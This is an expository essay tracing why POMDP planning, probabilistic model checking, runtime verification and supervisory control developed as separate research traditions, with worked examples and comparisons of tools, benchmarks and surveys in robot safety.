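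In 1965, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström showed that a controller with incomplete information about a Markov process can base its decisions on the belief, and he used dynamic programming to minimise the expected cost. In 1973, Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik gave an exact method for computing the best policy over a fixed number of steps. They proved that the optimal value, plotted against the belief, consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a computer can store it even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

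Suppose that, for the robot at the lane, a collision costs 20, a needless wait costs 1, and there is no more time to look. If the robot believes with probability *b* that a vehicle is coming, crossing costs 20*b* on average and waiting costs 1 − *b*. The optimal cost is the lower of these two lines, so it has two pieces, which meet at *b* = 1/21, or about 0.048. The robot should cross if *b* is below that value and wait if it is above.

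After one clear reading, the belief is 0.027, so the robot crosses. Its overall collision probability is then 0.02, twice the limit of 0.01 from the first section. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't include the limit. If the designer raises the cost of a collision above 36, the robot never crosses. The compromise from the first section, crossing after only half of the clear readings, meets the limit exactly, but no choice of collision cost makes it the only optimal policy. At a cost of exactly 36, it ties with always crossing after a clear reading and with never crossing.

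Boutilier and colleagues say this tradition aims to find plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals. A designer who wants a guarantee has to add it as a separate constraint or check the result afterwards.

### Claims about every run

The checking tradition began with computer programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed specifying them in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room when it is busy, and visit the break room at least once:

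$$\Box\Diamond O_1\ \wedge\ \Box\Diamond O_2\ \wedge\ \Box(C_{\text{busy}}\Rightarrow\neg C)\ \wedge\ \Diamond B$$

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed it independently at about the same time. A model checker explores every possible run of a finite model and either confirms that the model meets its specification or returns a run that violates it. A single bad run fails the system, however well it performs otherwise. Klauck and colleagues explain that when chance plays a role, a claim that nothing ever fails can be too strong, so probabilistic model checkers compute how likely a failure is.

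Synthesis was part of this tradition from the start. In 1957, Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit automatically from its specification. In their 1981 paper, Clarke and Emerson proposed synthesising the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes. In the late 1980s, Pnueli and Roni Rosner, among others, treated synthesis as a game that the program must win against every possible behaviour of its environment. This field is called reactive synthesis.

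Runtime verification kept the specifications used in model checking but gave up the model of the whole system, which for a large program is often too big to analyse or does not exist. It became a separate field around 2000, and a workshop series with that name began in 2001. The monitor evaluates the specification on a single run as events arrive. After a finite run, it can detect that the robot has entered a busy conference room, but it cannot confirm that the robot never will. It can also confirm that the robot has visited the break room, but if the robot has not done so yet, the monitor cannot rule out a later visit.

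Robotics researchers adopted runtime verification later. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found that the number using it rose substantially from 2013. They suggest that the technology needed time to mature and that researchers had first concentrated on checks during design.

### Supervisory control joined synthesis with safety

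Supervisory control, a branch of control engineering founded by Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham in 1987, combined synthesis, safety and partial observation early on. It deals with systems, such as factories, that move between discrete states when events occur. A supervisor watches the events and can block some of the possible next ones, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. The designer specifies the permitted sequences of events, and an algorithm computes a supervisor that keeps the system within them.

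In 1988, Feng Lin and Wonham worked out what such a supervisor can achieve if it does not see every event. If two histories look the same to it, it must make the same decision after both. Let *K* be the set of permitted sequences, including their beginnings, and let *s* and *s′* be two sequences in *K* that look the same. Their condition, observability, says that for every event σ,

$$s\sigma\in K\ \text{ and }\ s'\sigma\ \text{possible}\ \Longrightarrow\ s'\sigma\in K.$$

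If the desired behaviour *K* permits an event after one history, it must also permit that event after every history that looks the same to the supervisor, unless the event cannot happen there. A supervisor can enforce exactly *K* if *K* meets this condition and never requires blocking an event that the supervisor cannot block.

Suppose a tank has two valves and overflows if both open. The supervisor can block either valve but cannot see whether a valve has opened. The specification "at most one valve opens" violates the condition, because opening the second valve is safe if the first is closed but causes an overflow if the first is open, and the supervisor cannot tell which is the case. It can safely allow only the first valve to open, or only the second. Allowing everything that either choice allows would let both valves open, so there is no single most permissive supervisor.

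The belief-support shields in the grid worlds avoid this problem because a shield observes which of the permitted actions the agent takes. Otherwise they closely resemble Lin and Wonham's supervisors. Both ignore probabilities, track every state the system might be in, and block anything that could lead to a bad outcome.

Supervisory control and reactive synthesis both construct systems that are correct by design, yet they remained separate fields. MPI-SWS, a German research institute, describes them as closely related methods with significantly different technical details, supervisory control coming from control theory and reactive synthesis from computer science. *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (2019) modelled the same two examples in the typical style of each field, using TuLiP for reactive synthesis and Supremica for supervisory control. Since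 both fields do synthesis, a difference between building and checking cannot explain their separation, which more likely stems from their origins in different disciplines.

### Different questions, but often the same calculation

The simplest explanation for the larger separation is that planning researchers were looking for good policies and model-checking researchers were looking for possible failures. Norman and colleagues add that work on POMDPs in AI and planning usually optimises rewards that are discounted or limited to a fixed number of steps, while work in verification usually does not.

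This explanation works less well when both traditions ask about the probability of reaching a set of states. Planners want the policy that reaches a goal with the highest probability, and model checkers want to know how high that probability can get. In a fully observable MDP, both can repeatedly apply the same update:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\sum_{t}\Pr(t\mid s,a)\,V(t)$$

Here *V*(*s*) is the current estimate for state *s*, and *V* is fixed at 1 in goal states. Once the estimates converge, the planner can choose the best action in each state, and the model checker can report the probability of reaching a goal from the initial state.

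The two communities made this calculation faster in different ways. Model checkers have to support complicated temporal specifications, which often requires building the whole state space, so their developers worked on storing it compactly. Planning researchers used heuristic search, which skips parts of the state space that cannot belong to an optimal policy. Suppose a rover at a fork can reach its goal with probability 0.9 by going left, and an optimistic estimate puts the probability at no more than 0.8 if it goes right. The planner can then ignore everything on the right, even if that includes millions of states.

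Loops can keep optimistic estimates too high. If two cells lead to each other and both start with an estimate of 1, each estimate keeps the other at 1, even if the best way out succeeds with probability only 0.6. Planning researchers had mostly studied problems whose assumptions rule out this difficulty, but most public model-checking benchmarks don't meet those assumptions. A method called FRET, published in 2011, finds and removes such loops, so heuristic search can solve these problems too.

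The two traditions asked different questions, which explains why their algorithms diverged, but not why so few people compared them. Researchers already knew that verifying safety properties in non-probabilistic systems can be translated into a planning problem. According to *Compiling Probabilistic Model Checking into Probabilistic Planning*, by Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, nobody had explored the corresponding connection for probabilistic systems.

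Planning theorists also studied checking. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* treats evaluating a given plan and finding a good one as separate problems. Evaluating a loop-free plan written in a compact form is PP-complete, where PP is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of all random runs succeed. Finding such a plan is NP^PP-complete, which corresponds to guessing a plan and then evaluating it. Planning theorists therefore knew that checking was, at least in theory, a natural step within synthesis.

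### Undecidability came after the split

The dates do not support another explanation, that the split began when undecidability pushed planners towards approximations without guarantees. Madani, Hanks and Condon published their undecidability result for POMDPs in 1999, 34 years after Åström's paper. Azaria Paz proved a similar result for probabilistic automata in 1971, but Åström had already chosen to minimise expected cost by then.

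The problems that planners preferred are also not undecidable in the same way. With a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. With discounting, a program can stop looking ahead once later steps hardly matter. If each step is worth at most *R* and each further step counts γ times as much as the one before, everything after the first *n* steps is worth at most

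$$\frac{\gamma^n R}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.95 and *n* = 200, this is about 0.0007*R*. The probability that a rover ever hits an obstacle has no such cut-off, because a crash after 10,000 steps counts as much as a crash now.

Computing time more plausibly explains why planners gave up guarantees. In a problem with four actions and 36 observations, Smallwood and Sondik's method starts with up to four straight pieces. One step further back, it can generate 4 × 4³⁶ candidates, about 2 × 10²², before discarding the unnecessary ones. Planners would have needed approximations even if every problem had been decidable.

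Undecidability is a more plausible explanation for the slow arrival of verification tools. In 2017, Norman and colleagues noted that key POMDP problems are undecidable and that there had been little progress on practical verification techniques. They did not say that undecidability caused the slow progress, but it probably contributed.

### An adversary that sees everything

Model checking also had less need to account for partial observation. When a model leaves choices open, a model checker computes the worst case over all schedulers, which are rules for making those choices. A scheduler is the same mathematical object as a policy, and in ordinary MDP model checking its choices can depend on the full state.

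Norman, Parker and Zou (2015), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, give an example of the difference this makes. A system moves at random to one of two locations. To reach the target, a controller has to leave one of them immediately and the other after one unit of time. A controller that knows which location the system is in can always reach the target, but one that cannot tell them apart has to treat both alike, so it succeeds with probability at most 0.5.

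If the target is a failure, an analysis that assumes full visibility gives a worst-case probability of 1 when the true maximum is 0.5, which is too pessimistic but safe. If the target is a success, the same analysis yields a controller that always succeeds but that nobody can build. Norman and colleagues give the practical example of a wireless network scheduler, which cannot use information about the network that would take too long to collect.

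A model checker that ignores partial observation can still prove that a system is safe under all policies, but a synthesis program that ignores it may produce a useless controller. This difference probably explains why researchers who computed policies took up POMDPs decades before verification researchers built practical tools for them, though Norman and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

### Partial observation returns at runtime

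Someone who checks a finished policy can often avoid POMDPs, because a system with a fixed finite-state controller can be analysed as a Markov chain. Păsăreanu and colleagues verified TaxiNet this way, without computing beliefs.

In *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Teichteil-Königsbuch describes the same division of labour for MDPs, where a planner computes a policy and a model checker then validates the resulting Markov chain. He proposes to do both in a single pass by adding limits on the probabilities of certain runs to the optimisation.

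A monitor cannot avoid partial observation in this way, because it has to evaluate the current run from its readings. Early work on runtime verification mostly assumed that the monitor could observe every event in the specification. In 2011, Scott Stoller and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to estimate what had happened while a monitor's recording was switched off to save computing time. Their monitor again needed a probabilistic model, which runtime verification was originally meant to avoid.

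These points explain why the three approaches handle partial observation so differently, but they cannot be the root cause of the separation. Klauck and colleagues found the same separation in work on fully observable MDPs.

### Separate tools and separate benchmarks

Differences in software are the best-documented part of the separation. Model checkers and planners use different input languages. Klauck and colleagues wrote translators between Jani, a language for model checkers, and PPDDL, a language for probabilistic planners. They then ran three model checkers and two planners on problems from both communities.

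Overall, each community's tools did better on its own problems. However, heuristic search from planning was among the best methods on some model-checking problems, and value iteration from model checking was among the best on some planning problems.

Klauck and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the design of the benchmarks and to limitations of the tools. Many model-checking problems consist of several nearly identical parts. For example, ten machines with four conditions each have over a million joint states, but a model checker can exploit the repetition to store them compactly. Planning problems rarely have this structure, or their input files hide it. The planners work best with yes-or-no facts and slow down when a model uses numbers.

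Benchmarks probably help to maintain the split, because a new planner tested only on planning problems will look better than a model checker, and the reverse is true for a new model checker. They could not have caused it, since both communities had to exist before they could collect benchmarks. Shared benchmarks can counteract the separation. The translators contributed to a joint comparison of tools in 2019, and Klauck and colleagues added a preliminary version of heuristic search to a model checker.

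### Builders and certifiers

Engineering projects usually separate design from verification, often with a different team for each. A certifier receives a finished product and needs a method that works on any policy, however its builder obtained it. A builder can instead choose a policy that is easy to prove safe. These roles probably encouraged separate research, but none of the surveys and comparisons discussed here tests this.

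The roles also separate checks before deployment from monitoring during operation. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) write that traditional assurance often keeps evidence from development apart from evidence from operation, which makes the safety argument hard to maintain when the system changes. They propose a framework that links the two. For a robot that inspects a nuclear store, their software rewrites part of the safety argument whenever results from the model checker PRISM change. So far they have worked out only the design stage in detail, and have not yet built the link to runtime monitors.

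Separating the builder from the certifier can also be useful, because a mistake in a model they share, such as the omission of parallel approaches from the ACAS X model, affects both the policy and the check.

### How far the traditions have met

Norman and colleagues' work from 2015 and 2017 is the clearest counterexample to a strict separation. They treated verification and synthesis as two uses of one method for POMDPs, which they added to PRISM. Its bounds can show that a property holds for all policies, and the policy it constructs can show that the property holds for at least one.

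Recent surveys also cover synthesis and verification together. Manganaris and colleagues divide their survey into learning policies and verifying them, starting both from the same formal specifications. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, write that verification and synthesis "differ in scope and usage", but they present the same mathematical tools for both. One of these tools replaces a continuous random system with a finite model. If the system still has control inputs, the model is an MDP, for which the engineer can synthesise a policy; otherwise it is a Markov chain, which the engineer can verify.

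Counts of published papers show less overlap. Azaiez and colleagues found model checking in 130 of their 181 papers on autonomous robots, runtime verification in 24, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15. Only 31 papers (17%) combined several formal approaches, compared with 13% in a 2019 survey. The two surveys used different search methods, so the increase may not be real. A combination can also be two ways of checking, with no synthesis.

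The low counts for synthesis partly reflect the search terms. Azaiez and colleagues searched for several checking methods by name and acknowledge that this may have favoured those methods. The search would have missed a paper on POMDP planning that never uses a term such as "formal synthesis" or "model checking".

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) chose a more balanced sample of 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery. They classified 43 as verification, 36 as control and 25 as runtime assurance. They counted each paper only under its main area, so these figures don't show how many papers span two areas. The seven most common venues included conferences on control, robotics, verification, AI and runtime verification.

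Li and colleagues also recorded 423 assumptions on which the papers' guarantees depend, and found that authors often describe those about sensing and perception too vaguely. Samari and colleagues write that controllers in their field typically use state feedback, meaning they choose actions based on the system's actual state. Much of the work that now unites synthesis and verification therefore still assumes that the controller can observe the state.
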